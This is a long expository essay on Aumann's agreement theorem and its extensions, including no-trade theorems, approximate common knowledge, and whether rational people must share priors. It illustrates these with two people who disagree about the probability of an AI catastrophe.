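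The result applies directly to the Delphi method. Ideal participants with a common prior would converge by learning rather than by drifting towards the middle. Real participants do less well. In *Public and Private Information*, McKelvey and Page (1990) found that laboratory participants pooled only part of their information.

### Why an offer to bet is informative

If two people have different probabilities for an event, they can usually find a bet that each expects to profit from. Suppose Ruth gives 40% and Paul 4% to an event that will be settled within a year. Paul offers to sell her a ticket for $20 that pays $100 if the event happens. The ticket is worth $40 to Ruth and $4 to Paul, so both want the deal. But each should now ask why the other is willing to trade.

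Suppose Ruth and Paul share a prior, care only about expected winnings, and have common knowledge that each expects a gain. Ruth must then expect a gain in each of her groups within M, so her average gain over M, weighted by the prior, is positive. By the same reasoning, Paul's is positive too. But whatever one wins the other loses, so the two averages must add up to zero, which is impossible if both are positive. This is the adding-up step of Aumann's proof with money in place of probabilities. Here, though, neither person needs to know how much the other expects to gain, because common knowledge that both are willing to bet is enough.

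In *Don't Bet on It* (1982, published in a journal in 1983), Geanakoplos and Sebenius modelled two people discussing whether to accept such a bet. If the two have a common prior and their partitions are common knowledge, discussing whether the bet is acceptable reveals enough private information to make it unacceptable.

An example in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) shows how much reasoning this takes. Ruth wins a dollar from Paul if a claim is true and pays him a dollar if it is false. There are five possible signals, and neither person can always tell which one has occurred. The table divides 100 points of prior probability among the possibilities.

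| Signal | Claim true | Claim false | Ruth's group | Paul's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 (actual) | 5 | 5 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4, 5 |

Ruth knows that the signal is 3 or 4, which makes the claim true with probability 2/3. Paul knows that the signal is 2 or 3, which makes the claim false with probability 2/3. If they think no further, both accept.

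A slightly more careful Ruth considers what she can infer from Paul's acceptance. If the signal is 3, he gives the claim a 2/3 probability of being false. If it is 4, he can't distinguish it from 5, and he gives a probability of 5/9. He would accept either way, so she learns nothing and still accepts. Paul reasons in the same way about her. Each now knows that the other is willing, but they still bet because, as in Aumann's example, mutual knowledge isn't enough to rule out disagreement.

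If the signal were 1, Paul would know that the claim was probably true and would refuse the bet. So if Ruth saw {1, 2}, Paul would accept only if the signal were 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. Paul can likewise work out that he should refuse when he sees {4, 5}, because Ruth would refuse at 5 and he would lose on average at 4. In her actual position, Ruth therefore realises that Paul will accept only if the signal is 3 and not 4. At 3 the claim is equally likely to be true or false, so the bet she had valued at 33 cents is worth nothing, and the slightest dislike of risk would make her decline.

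A spoken negotiation reaches the same result with less effort. If Ruth says she would accept, she rules out signal 5. If Paul takes this into account and says he would accept too, he rules out signals 1 and 4. Ruth then knows the signal is 3 and no longer wants to accept.

### The no-trade theorem

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended the point from bets to all voluntary trade. They open with a grain trader who receives a private crop report halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. Their theorem implies that, under certain assumptions, he cannot profit from the report, whatever the rules of the market.

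Milgrom and Stokey assume that earlier trading has left the traders in a Pareto-optimal position, where no further deal could help one person without hurting another. Everyone then receives private information. They also assume that no trader is risk-seeking, and that when a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone involved. Finally, they assume that the traders have "concordant beliefs", meaning that the traders agree on how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. Under these assumptions, everyone is indifferent between trading and not trading, and if everyone is strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place.

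The proof turns a deal made after the news into a plan made before it. Suppose it were common knowledge that everyone accepted some trade and that at least one person strictly gained. Before the signals arrived, the traders could have agreed to carry out that trade if the true state turned out to lie in the relevant group of the meet, and otherwise to do nothing. Judged in advance, this plan would have made one person better off and nobody worse off. But their starting position was supposed to leave no such improvement. (The plan may depend on the signals as well as on the facts that matter for payoffs. Milgrom and Stokey replace it with its average given those facts, and traders who dislike risk and interpret signals alike will be at least as happy with that.)

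Concordant beliefs are a weaker requirement than a common prior. Ruth and Paul could give a claim different prior probabilities, so long as they agreed on the likelihood ratio of every piece of evidence. They might well have bet on their difference in priors in the earlier round of trading, but private information that one of them received afterwards could not lead them to bet again. The theorem therefore separates different priors from private information, as explanations of their disagreement, more cleanly than Aumann's does.

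Prices move even though nobody trades. Suppose a $1 ticket on some event costs 10 cents and a ticket against it costs 90. Ruth then receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, and Paul independently receives evidence with a ratio of 3/8. In the equilibrium that Milgrom and Stokey construct, the relative price of the tickets is multiplied by both ratios, a combined factor of 2.25, so the first ticket rises to 20 cents. Anyone can calculate this factor from the price change and multiply their own prior odds by it, without knowing the other traders' priors, wealth or tastes. Milgrom and Stokey write that the price change "swamps" private signals, meaning that a trader could forget her own and lose nothing.

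They admitted that this raises awkward questions. Why would traders pay to gather information if they can't profit from it? And how does information get into the price if informed people neither trade nor rely on what they privately know? Milgrom and Stokey thought that only a model of how prices form could answer these questions, and they noted that their theorem would apply to any such model with fully rational expectations.

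The usual reply is that real traders have other reasons to trade, which the assumption of a Pareto-optimal start excludes. A farmer who wants a guaranteed price for his harvest will sell grain futures even to someone who may know more about the crop, because the security is worth more to him than the small loss he expects. Other people sell because they need cash. An informed trader can profit from both kinds of seller and go unnoticed, since nobody can tell whether an order is based on information or need. Trading volume is therefore weak evidence about whether people share priors.

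The reply is much weaker for two people who make a side bet with nothing to insure. They may bet because they enjoy it or want to show publicly that they mean what they say. They may also have different priors, read the same evidence differently, or each think the other has reasoned badly. Private information can also lead to a bet if both stop at the second stage of reasoning in the five-signal example, as many people surely would, but the bet then depends as much on their stopping there as on the information. If Paul trusts Ruth's judgement and believes she wants the $20 ticket because of something she can't tell him, he should refuse to sell it at that price and raise his own probability.

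## 1989 to 2026: when mutual knowledge is imperfect

Every result so far requires something to be common knowledge, which people rarely achieve in full by talking to each other. If the theorem failed whenever Ruth had the slightest doubt that Paul had heard and believed her number, it would hardly apply to real disputes.

Two 1989 papers seem to give opposite answers. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved that slight doubt allows only slight disagreement. Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which people have almost common knowledge, in one sense of "almost", but behave as if they had none.

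### Replacing certainty with high probability

Monderer and Samet weakened knowledge to high probability. A person p-believes an event if their credence in it is at least p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. As with common knowledge, one condition can replace this infinite list. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, define an event as p-self-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens. A fact is then common p-belief if a p-self-evident event has happened and everyone p-believes the fact whenever that event happens.

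Monderer and Samet proved that if two people share a prior and their posteriors for an event are common p-belief, those posteriors can differ by at most 2(1 − p). *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman 1993) lowered the limit to 1 − p. The gap is then at most 1 percentage point when p = 0.99 and 10 points when p = 0.9. When p = 1 there can be no gap, as in Aumann's theorem. Ruth's 40% and Paul's 4% are 36 points apart, so if they share a prior, their credences can't be common p-belief for any p above 0.64.

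The proof adapts Aumann's adding-up step. Let C be the set of states in which the posteriors are common p-belief, and let R be the union of Ruth's groups in which she gives C a probability of at least p. Her posterior is the same in all of these groups, so it equals the prior probability of the event given R. C lies inside R and has at least a share p of R's probability. Let c be the probability of the event given C. Ruth's posterior is lowest if the event never happens in the rest of R, which makes it at least pc, and highest if the event always happens there, which makes it at most pc + (1 − p). The same limits apply to Paul's posterior, so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

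In a simple example, Ruth and Paul both give a claim 90%, and both know that Ruth is about to look up the answer. She finds that the claim is true and moves to 100%, while Paul, who hasn't heard from her, stays at 90%. He thinks there is a 90% chance that she is now at 100%, so their posteriors are common 0.9-belief and differ by 10 percentage points, which is the limit. The gap disappears once she tells him her number.

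### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) approximated common knowledge differently, by keeping many but not all levels of "I know that you know". In a simplified version of the game, Ruth and Paul can each join a project or stay out. Staying out earns nothing. Joining earns $1 if conditions are good and the other person joins too, and otherwise loses $2. Conditions are good with probability 49% (the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*), and only Ruth learns whether they are.

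If conditions are good, Ruth's computer sends a message to Paul's, which automatically confirms it. Hers then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive, as 1% of messages do. Each person sees only how many messages their own computer has sent. After a hundred messages, they have about a hundred levels of mutual knowledge that conditions are good. Both could join and earn $1 each if the good conditions were common knowledge, but neither ever joins, however many messages arrive.

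1. If conditions are bad, Ruth knows it and stays out.
2. If Paul has received nothing, conditions are bad with a probability of about 99%, so he stays out.
3. If Ruth has sent one message and had no reply, either her message failed to arrive or Paul's confirmation did. The first possibility is slightly more likely than the second, because a confirmation can fail only if her message arrived. So she gives a little over 50% to Paul's having received nothing and staying out. Joining would lose her about 51 cents on average, even if he joined in the other case.
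4. If Paul has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, he gives a little over 50% to Ruth's being in the position just described, so he stays out too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

After a single message has arrived, both are certain that conditions are good, so their credences about conditions agree. A credence is a weighted average over states, so improbable states can change it only slightly. Pacuit and Yang show that the bound on disagreement follows from this property. If each of two events makes the other at least 90% likely, conditioning on one instead of the other changes the credence in anything else by at most 10 points. The choice between joining and staying out, however, is all-or-nothing, and the better option depends on what the other person does. Doubt about one message can therefore reverse one person's choice, which reverses the other's,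 and so on up the chain of messages.

The two 1989 results also measure closeness to common knowledge differently. However long the exchange lasts, each person thinks it slightly more likely than not that their last message failed to arrive. The fact that conditions are good therefore never becomes common p-belief for any p of 0.5 or more. If it were common p-belief with p above 2/3, joining would be worthwhile for anyone who expected the other person to reason the same way.

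*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that a mediator can solve the problem with far fewer levels of knowledge. Suppose that when conditions are good, a mediator sends Ruth and Paul one message each, and each message independently has a 1% chance of failing to arrive. Someone who gets a message knows that conditions are good. They don't know that the other person knows this too, but they can be 99% sure, so joining earns 97 cents on average if everyone who gets a message joins. Sending each person one message can therefore help them coordinate more than having them exchange a hundred confirmations.

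Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, studied finite models in which people's priors differ but give positive probability to the same states. He proved that for any such model and any finite number of levels, there is another finite model in which people share a prior and have exactly the same beliefs and knowledge as in the original model up to that level. So Ruth and Paul could share a prior, disagree by 36 points, and each know the other's credence, know that the other knows it, and so on for a million levels. By the bound on common p-belief, they would need serious doubts about some later level. It is hard to imagine a person having such a doubt, so the result is a better argument against counting levels than an explanation of why people disagree.

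### Assumptions that must themselves be common knowledge

Even if Ruth's and Paul's credences are common knowledge, the theorem depends on further things being common knowledge between them. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four that Aumann's statement of the theorem leaves out:

- which prior they share;
- that each of them conditions that prior on their evidence;
- that anyone who knows something knows that they know it;
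- that each of them updates only on truths.

Each assumption can hold for both people without being common knowledge. Lederman notes, for example, that rational people could share a prior without knowing what it is.

His first countermodel has six states, numbered 1 to 6, and the event is that the number is even. Ruth and Paul stand in here for the two people he calls Evens and Odds. Ruth's prior gives each state probability 1/6. Paul has the same prior when the true state is 1, 2 or 3, but when it is 4, 5 or 6, his prior gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the other five states.

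| State | Even? | Ruth's group | Ruth's posterior | Paul's group | Paul's prior | Paul's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | no | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | same as Ruth's | 1/3 |
| 2 | yes | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | same as Ruth's | 1/3 |
| 3 | no | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | same as Ruth's | 1/3 |
| 4 | yes | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4, 5, 6 | different | 1/3 |
| 5 | no | 5, 6 | 1/2 | 4, 5, 6 | different | 1/3 |
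| 6 | yes | 5, 6 | 1/2 | 4, 5, 6 | different | 1/3 |

In states 4 to 6, Paul's prior puts 1/9 + 1/9 on the even numbers out of a total of 6/9, so his posterior is 1/3. In every state, Ruth's posterior is 1/2 and Paul's is 1/3, so both are common knowledge.

In the true state, Ruth and Paul have the same prior, and both know it. Both have conditioned correctly on true evidence. But Paul can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Ruth couldn't rule out state 4, where his prior would differ from hers. So Paul doesn't know that Ruth knows they share a prior. If he had used Ruth's prior in every state, he would have said 2/3 in states 4 to 6, and his two possible answers would have averaged 1/2, as Aumann's proof requires.

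Common knowledge that they have the *same* prior would not guarantee agreement either. In another of Lederman's models, two people commonly know that they share a prior, but not which one, and they commonly know that their credences are 2/3 and 1/2. He argues that ideally rational people could be in this position, because the right prior might depend on unknown laws of physics or unknown mathematics.

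In his example for the third assumption, a woman looks at a rectangle from a distance and can't detect differences in height or width of less than 0.6 cm. She can't tell a 10 × 10 cm rectangle from a 10.5 × 10.5 cm one, or a 10.5 × 10.5 cm rectangle from an 11 × 10.5 cm one, but she can tell the 10 × 10 cm rectangle from the 11 × 10.5 cm one. Her groups therefore overlap, and she can know something without knowing that she knows it. Whichever shape she sees, she assigns probability 1/2 to the rectangle being one of the extreme shapes, while a man who sees nothing assigns 5/8. The adding-up step fails because the middle shapes belong to several of her groups and so count several times.

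People who reason imperfectly sometimes still can't agree to disagree. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, gives the example of scientists who would notice gamma rays if the ozone layer were decaying, but who learn nothing from the absence of gamma rays because they never thought to look. Geanakoplos proved that two conditions on a person's information are necessary and sufficient to rule out agreeing to disagree. The person must always regard the true state as possible, and their groups of states must be "balanced". Roughly, this means one can give the groups weights, some perhaps negative, so that the weights of the groups containing each state add up to one. The scientists meet both conditions, but the woman looking at rectangles doesn't meet the second.

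### How much disagreement the doubts allow

The false-belief case is the most realistic of the four and allows the largest disagreements. Suppose Ruth and Paul share a prior of 10% for a claim that is in fact true. Ruth has learned that it is true and is certain of it. Paul has no evidence and thinks she would be just as certain if the claim were false, so he learns nothing from her certainty and stays at 10%. In the true state, neither has a false belief and both have conditioned the same prior correctly, yet it can be common belief between them that their probabilities are 90 points apart.

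Lederman concludes that open disagreement doesn't prove that people have different priors. His models establish this, and they count against attempts, such as those of the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, to treat the theorem as a robust result about human beings. But the models show only that disagreement is possible. How far apart people's opinions can be depends on how much doubt they have about each other's reasoning.

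Suppose Ruth's reasoning is beyond doubt, but Paul might reason badly or from a different prior. Let M be the smallest event that is common knowledge, and let f be the share of M's prior probability in states where Paul does either. By Aumann's proof, Ruth's posterior is the probability of the claim given all of M. Paul's posterior is the probability of the claim given only the part of M where he reasons properly. Leaving out a share f of M can change a probability by at most f, so the gap between the posteriors is at most f. In the six-state example, f is 1/2 and the gap is 1/6. In the false-belief example, f and the gap are both 90%.

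If the assumptions hold in 99% of M, then, a shared prior again leaves room for a gap of at most one point. For Ruth's 40% and Paul's 4%, the same method gives these minimum amounts of doubt:

| Whose reasoning is in doubt | Least share of M in which it must fail |
|---|---|
| Only Paul's | 37.5% |
| Only Ruth's | 90% |
| Both | about 26% each |

Ruth's figure is so high because, if Paul's reasoning is beyond doubt, the claim has a probability of only 4% given M. The states in which she properly reaches 40% can then make up at most a tenth of M.

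These are large doubts, but people in bitter disputes often think the other side would say the same thing whatever the facts were. If Ruth can't share her evidence, Paul's doubt may last even if it is unfounded and he is reasoning well.

### Ambiguity

Joseph Halpern and Willemien Kets dropped another assumption, that people mean the same thing by the same words, in work that includes *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* (2015). Suppose that by "catastrophe" Ruth means an event that kills a tenth of humanity, while Paul means extinction. They could then have a common prior, no private information, and common knowledge that Ruth says 40% and Paul says 4%. The theorem still applies to each definition separately, so if both stated a credence for each definition, Ruth's would have to match Paul's in both cases. Unlike a secret, this source of disagreement is usually easy to remove by asking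 what the other person means.

### Generalisations of 2025 and 2026

Pacuit and Yang recently examined which parts of the theorem's mathematics are essential by giving up numerical probabilities. In their models, people rate events on any scale of plausibility that has a top, a bottom and at least a partial order. Disagreement is still limited if the scale meets three requirements. First, it must have a suitable form of addition. Second, if an event's plausibility lies between two values in each of several non-overlapping cases, it must also lie between them when the cases are combined. Third, the scale must either have a form of multiplication or satisfy two conditions that make plausibilities comparable. Common belief to degree d then limits the gap between people's ratings to the difference between the top of the scale and d. For belief models that don't meet these requirements, Pacuit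 and Yang report that the result typically fails or becomes trivial.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues keep probabilities but measure approximate common knowledge with two numbers, ε and δ. Suppose a fact holds throughout some event, except on a share ε of the event's probability. Suppose also that each person can identify the event with errors whose total probability is at most a share δ of the event's. If the fact is that the two posteriors have certain values, those values differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), provided that 3δ + 2ε ≤ 1. With both numbers at 1%, the limit is about 3 points. For the limit to reach 36 points, both would have to be nearly 14%. Unlike the earlier results on common p-belief, this one also covers models with uncountably many states, such as those in which a measurement can take any value on a continuous scale.

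They also show that when people with a common prior know only a range for each other's credence, the two ranges must overlap if they are exact common knowledge. If Ruth says only that her credence is between 30% and 50%, and Paul says his is under 10%, it can't be common knowledge that both statements describe what they think now.

*Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) drops both the common prior and information partitions. Each person has a set of probabilities for each piece of information they might receive, including information they had given zero probability. Common certainty of the credences still implies full agreement if both people are certain of their own credences, treat whatever they are certain of as part of their information, and have the same probabilities given the smallest event containing the true state that either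 of them could receive as information.

Their counterexample has four states, a to d, and both people start out certain of d. When the true state is b, one learns that it is b or c and becomes certain of b. The other learns that it is a, b or c and becomes certain of c. It is then common certainty that one gives b a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, although they started with the same prior. That prior gave a, b and c zero probability, so it could not determine what either should believe once d was ruled out. Each became certain of more than their information established, which breaks the condition on certainty. If Ruth's secret were something that neither she nor Paul had thought possible, a common prior of this kind would not ensure that they interpreted it the same way.

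## 1995 to 2012: must rational people share a prior?

Without a common prior, Ruth and Paul could tell each other everything they know, reason perfectly, and still openly disagree forever. Suppose they have pooled all their evidence and agree on its likelihood ratios, but she is still at 40% and he is still at 4%. Her odds are 16 times his and will stay so whatever they learn, because new evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 10 would take her to 87% and him to 29%, a wider gap than before. Neither has a reason to move towards the other, because the other's number gives them no new information.

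Private information plays no part in a disagreement like this. Whether it can happen between rational people depends on whether rational people can have different priors.

### What would a prior be?

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their prior probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. He thought perhaps the most compelling argument against the common prior was that it rules out public disagreement, which often occurs among apparently rational people. In his view, the assumption would therefore fail to explain important features of the world.

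The argument is weaker than it looks, because people who seem rational may still doubt each other's reasoning. Aumann and Lederman both pointed out that such doubts can also explain open disagreement.

The economist Faruk Gul made a more basic objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998). Aumann had used a common prior to argue in 1987 that anyone with a Bayesian view of the world must accept a form of game-theoretic equilibrium. Gul distinguished two ways to read the model. On one reading, it only summarises people's present beliefs, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs, so the prior stage is meaningless because nobody was ever in it. On the other, the prior describes a real earlier stage, a reading Gul called "distinctively non-Bayesian". Ruth and Paul were never in a state of shared ignorance about AI, because they had already led different lives by the time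 either had an opinion about it.

Aumann replied in the same journal that year. According to Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Aumann held that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. This principle only needs there to be an answer to what someone with just Ruth and Paul's shared information *ought* to think, whether or not there was ever a time when they knew only that.

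Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, met Gul's objection differently, by characterising a common prior in terms of people's present beliefs. One such characterisation is that, in a finite model, people's posteriors are consistent with a common prior if and only if there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that they all expect to gain. One direction follows from the no-trade results, and several economists proved the other in the 1990s.

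This gives the assumption a meaning, but it doesn't show that rational people must satisfy it. Suppose a middleman pays Paul $10 for a promise of $100 if the catastrophe happens, and sells Ruth the same promise for $35. He makes $25 for certain. If one person's credences allowed this, that person would be incoherent, but here the loss falls on two people jointly, and each is happy with their half of the deal. Someone who thinks rationality requires only that each person be coherent will see nothing wrong.

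### How far from common?

An example in Hellman (2013), *Almost Common Priors*, shows that people who start with different priors may still be unable to disagree openly. There are eight states. Ruth initially gives states 1 to 6 a probability of 1/9 each, and states 7 and 8 a probability of 1/6 each. Paul gives states 1 to 4 a probability of 1/16 each, and states 5 to 8 a probability of 3/16 each. So they start out disagreeing about how likely the state is to be above 4, with Ruth at 56% and Paul at 75%.

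Ruth then learns which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8} contains the true state, and Paul learns whether it is above 4. Each now considers all the states they haven't ruled out equally likely. They would have the same posteriors if both had started with all eight states equally likely, so Aumann's theorem applies, although they never shared that prior.

For this reason, Hellman ignores the priors people actually had. He considers every prior that could have produced Ruth's present posteriors and every prior that could have produced Paul's, and picks the closest pair. The "prior distance" δ is the most that these two priors differ on any event. When both people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the gap between them is at most δ. So if it is common knowledge that one person puts an event at 40% and the other at 4%, δ must be at least 0.36. Similarly, if neither person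 can win or lose more than $100 on a bet, it can't be common knowledge that both expect to gain more than $100 × δ.

Slightly different priors therefore allow only slight disagreement, which answers the old complaint that a model without a common prior can produce any result. Hellman also proves that new information never increases δ, and that δ reaches zero after a limited number of steps in which someone learns to tell more states apart. This guarantee is less helpful when all the evidence is public, because his condition implies that if Ruth and Paul always learn the same things, δ is sure to reach zero only when they know the true state exactly.

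### Does evidence fix one credence?

Aumann's principle is close to what philosophers call the uniqueness thesis, which holds that, given a body of evidence, only one credence in any claim is rational. Permissivists deny this. If the thesis is true, perfectly rational people share a prior, since a prior is the credence that their shared evidence supports. But sharing a prior doesn't imply that the thesis is true, since two people might share one only because they had the same teachers.

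An old puzzle supports the permissivists. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and nobody knows anything else about them. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube's edge will be 1 cm or less is 1/2. If all volumes up to 8 cm³ are equally likely, it is 1/8. Both answers spread probability evenly over the possibilities, and it is hard to see why only one of them would be rational. Finding a neutral way to describe the possibilities is much harder for a catastrophe caused by AI than for a cube.

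The case for uniqueness is that permissivism seems to make opinions arbitrary. If the shared evidence permits both 40% and 4%, Ruth might as well have flipped a coin to choose between them, and she has little basis for telling Paul that he ought to act on her choice. Permissivists can reply that she judges the evidence by her own standards, which she did not pick from a set of options. This reply does not explain why she should trust the standards she happens to have.

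The uniqueness thesis would not resolve much in practice even if it were true. Nobody can calculate the one rational prior for an AI catastrophe, so careful people would still arrive at different approximations. Their disagreement would last just as long, although it would result from imperfect reasoning rather than rational differences in priors.

### Where priors come from

Hanson argues for common priors without assuming uniqueness. He starts from the idea that it can be irrational to keep a belief after learning where it came from. For example, someone convinced that fleas sing should probably drop that belief after learning that an experimenter altered their brain to give them odd beliefs.

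Standard models can't represent this reasoning because they make everyone's prior common knowledge in every state. Hanson enlarges the model so that each state specifies both the facts and the prior each person received. A pre-prior is a probability distribution over these enlarged states, and it represents what a person would think before learning anyone's prior, including their own.

He then requires each person's prior and pre-prior to fit together, a condition he calls pre-rationality. If q is Ruth's pre-prior, and p₁ and p₂ are the priors that she and Paul receive, then for every event E:

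q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Ruth's prior must therefore equal her pre-prior conditioned on who received which prior. The blog post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* informally describes this condition as requiring an agent to treat the details of its own creation like an update.

Suppose that a fair coin toss determines Ruth's and Paul's priors for the catastrophe. The coin lands heads, which gives Ruth a prior of 40% and Paul a prior of 4%. If it had landed tails, their priors would have been swapped.

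1. By the condition, Ruth's pre-prior must give the catastrophe 40% conditional on heads, because that is her prior if the coin lands heads.
2. For the same reason, it must give the catastrophe 4% conditional on tails.
3. A coin toss has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so her pre-prior should give the same probability in both cases.
4. These requirements conflict. If Ruth accepts that the coin is irrelevant, the two priors it hands out must be equal.

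To keep the unequal priors, she would have to think that the coin's result is correlated with whether a catastrophe is coming. With the numbers above, she would have to believe that it lands heads 91% of the time if one is coming and only 38% of the time if not. Paul would have to believe the same about tails.

Ruth and Paul don't need a common pre-prior, because the argument concerns the consistency of one person's beliefs. It is enough that Ruth thinks the catastrophe would be just as likely if she and Paul had received each other's priors. So people whose priors differ must disagree about where those priors came from, which is how the paper got its title.

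Real priors don't come from coins, but Hanson thinks that genes are similar in the relevant way. If there is a gene for optimism, Mendel's rules give a brother and sister the same chance of inheriting it, and nobody inherits it *because* optimism is warranted. Two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is finite can't both obey the condition and attribute their disagreement to genes of this sort. Each must believe that his own prior tracks the size of the universe, and that the other's does so only as far as it varies with his own. Hanson sees little support for such beliefs in what scientists know about heredity or upbringing. (A self-favouring prior, which says without evidence that one reasons better than others, would supply them.)

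### Objections to pre-priors

The most obvious objection is that nobody has a pre-prior. Hanson grants that pre-priors are counterfactual, since they describe beliefs a person might have had before she had any actual beliefs. The objection extends Gul's complaint about priors to pre-priors. Coherence constrains Ruth's actual credences, but it is not clear why they should also have to fit those of an imaginary earlier self. Hanson can reply that Ruth has real opinions about coins, genes and schooling, and that the pre-prior only puts them in a form she can compare with her prior. His results also hold when the pre-prior takes account of everything she has since learned about how people acquire their beliefs.

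A person could also have a pre-prior and reasonably refuse to obey the condition, because it applies to every prior she might have received, including absurd ones. Suppose that tails would have made Ruth certain that fleas sing. The condition then requires her pre-prior to assign probability 1 to fleas singing, given that the coin lands tails. Ruth would more naturally say that if the coin had landed tails, she would have been wrong about fleas.

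She might therefore accept the condition only for the prior she actually received, in which case the argument fails. She can give the catastrophe 40% whether the coin lands heads or tails, and think she would have been mistaken had she received the 4% prior. Paul can give it 4% either way. They then disagree about the catastrophe even though they agree that the coin was fair and irrelevant to it. But each must think that an irrelevant coin happened to give them the better prior and the other person the worse one, which is uncomfortable to believe with no other evidence. I think the dispute lies here rather than in the algebra, which is trivial.

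Hanson has also answered Morris's question about utilities. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he argues that calling an event unlikely means something different from saying that one cares little about it, so people are not free to vary their probabilities as they vary their tastes. This is plausible, but it shows only that something other than taste constrains probabilities. Permissivists can accept this and still hold that the constraint allows more than one rational prior.

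### When nobody knows the other's prior

If people have different priors, private information matters again, because a listener may not know how much of an opinion comes from evidence and how much from the speaker's prior. In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2012) worked out what happens when such people repeatedly state their opinions truthfully.

In their model, people estimate a number. Each has a prior estimate and one private reading with a random error. Everyone knows the bell curves that the prior estimates are drawn from, but each person sees only their own estimate. In the simplest case, where all the uncertainties are the same size, a person's opening statement is midway between their prior estimate and their reading. If Ruth opens with "20 years", she might have a prior of 30 and a reading of 10, or a prior of 10 and a reading of 30. Paul wants to learn from her reading,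 but he thinks her prior has nothing to do with the truth. Since he can't tell the two apart in her statement, he gives it less weight than he would if he knew her prior.

Suppose people like Ruth have priors that average 0, and people like Paul have priors that average 2. Ruth and Paul themselves each have a prior of 1 and a reading of 1, so each gives a first estimate of 1. Ruth thinks 1 is low for someone like Paul, so she suspects his reading was low and lowers her estimate to 0.8. Paul thinks 1 is high for someone like Ruth and raises his to 1.2. They had the same priors, evidence and first estimates, but they disagree after sharing those estimates. If they had known each other's priors, both would have stayed at 1.

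Further rounds don't help if the priors are independent. Ruth calculated her 0.8 from the two opening statements and the known averages, so Paul could have worked it out before she said it. Some of the private information therefore stays private, however long they talk.

The result is very different if the priors are correlated, so that Ruth can use her own prior to estimate Paul's. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, both groups' priors average 0, and both people open with 0.9. If Ruth's prior is 0, she expects Paul's to be low too, so she infers that he had a high reading and moves to 1.1. If her prior is 0.9, she attributes more of his 0.9 to his prior and moves only to 1.0. Paul can therefore infer her prior from her reaction and then calculate her reading. After two rounds, each knows everything the other knows, and the only remaining disagreement comes from their priors. Here, it is a third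 of the original difference between the priors.

In theory, any correlation is enough. But Sethi and Yildiz note that people would need far more statistical sophistication than when priors are known, and a weak correlation also requires extreme precision. With a correlation of 0.01, changing Ruth's prior by a whole unit would change her second statement by only 0.002, which rounding to one decimal place would hide.

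When priors are independent and a fixed amount of information is spread over a larger and larger group, each person's opinion comes to depend almost entirely on their prior, and others learn almost nothing from hearing it. In the limit, people disagree as much as if nobody had received any information. A large opinion poll may be close to this situation.

The mechanism also suggests that Ruth can help Paul without disclosing her secret, by telling him what she thought before she learned it. If she says she went from 10% to 40%, he can work out that her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 6 and apply this to his own odds. If his 4% rests on separate evidence, he moves to 20%. He has to trust her honesty and her reading of the evidence, but he doesn't have to accept her prior. However, people's memories of what they used to think are not very reliable.

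### When shared evidence fails to bring agreement

Public evidence doesn't always produce a common prior, although one defence of the assumption is that long shared experience should. Sethi and Yildiz cite surveys about the murder trial of the American football star O.J. Simpson in 1994 and 1995. During jury selection, 54% of white respondents and 10% of black respondents thought him guilty or probably guilty. The figures were 70% and 12% by the end of the closing arguments, and 63% and 15% after the verdict. Both groups could follow the same trial, but they may have had very different experience of how trustworthy the police were.

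Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that even unlimited shared evidence can fail to bring agreement if people are slightly unsure how to interpret it. Suppose Ruth and Paul want to know whether AI systems are dangerous. Ruth starts with a probability of 2/3 that they are, and Paul starts with 1/3. They both watch an endless series of public tests, each of which comes out alarming or reassuring. Ruth is 99.9% sure that the tests are right about 70% of the time, give or take half a percentage point. Paul is just as sure that they are right about 72% of the time. Each leaves a 0.1% chance that the tests could have any success rate, in which case the results provide no evidence about danger.

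In the long run, 70% of the tests are alarming. Ruth expected exactly this if the systems are dangerous, so she becomes almost certain that they are. Paul expected about 72% alarming results if they are dangerous and 28% if they are safe. Since 70% matches neither, he decides that the tests are uninformative and returns to a probability of 1/3 that the systems are dangerous. Whatever the long-run frequency, at least one of them will fail to learn the answer, and their probabilities will end up at least 1/3 apart. Both can foresee this, and each is nearly certain from the start that the other will be the one who fails to learn.

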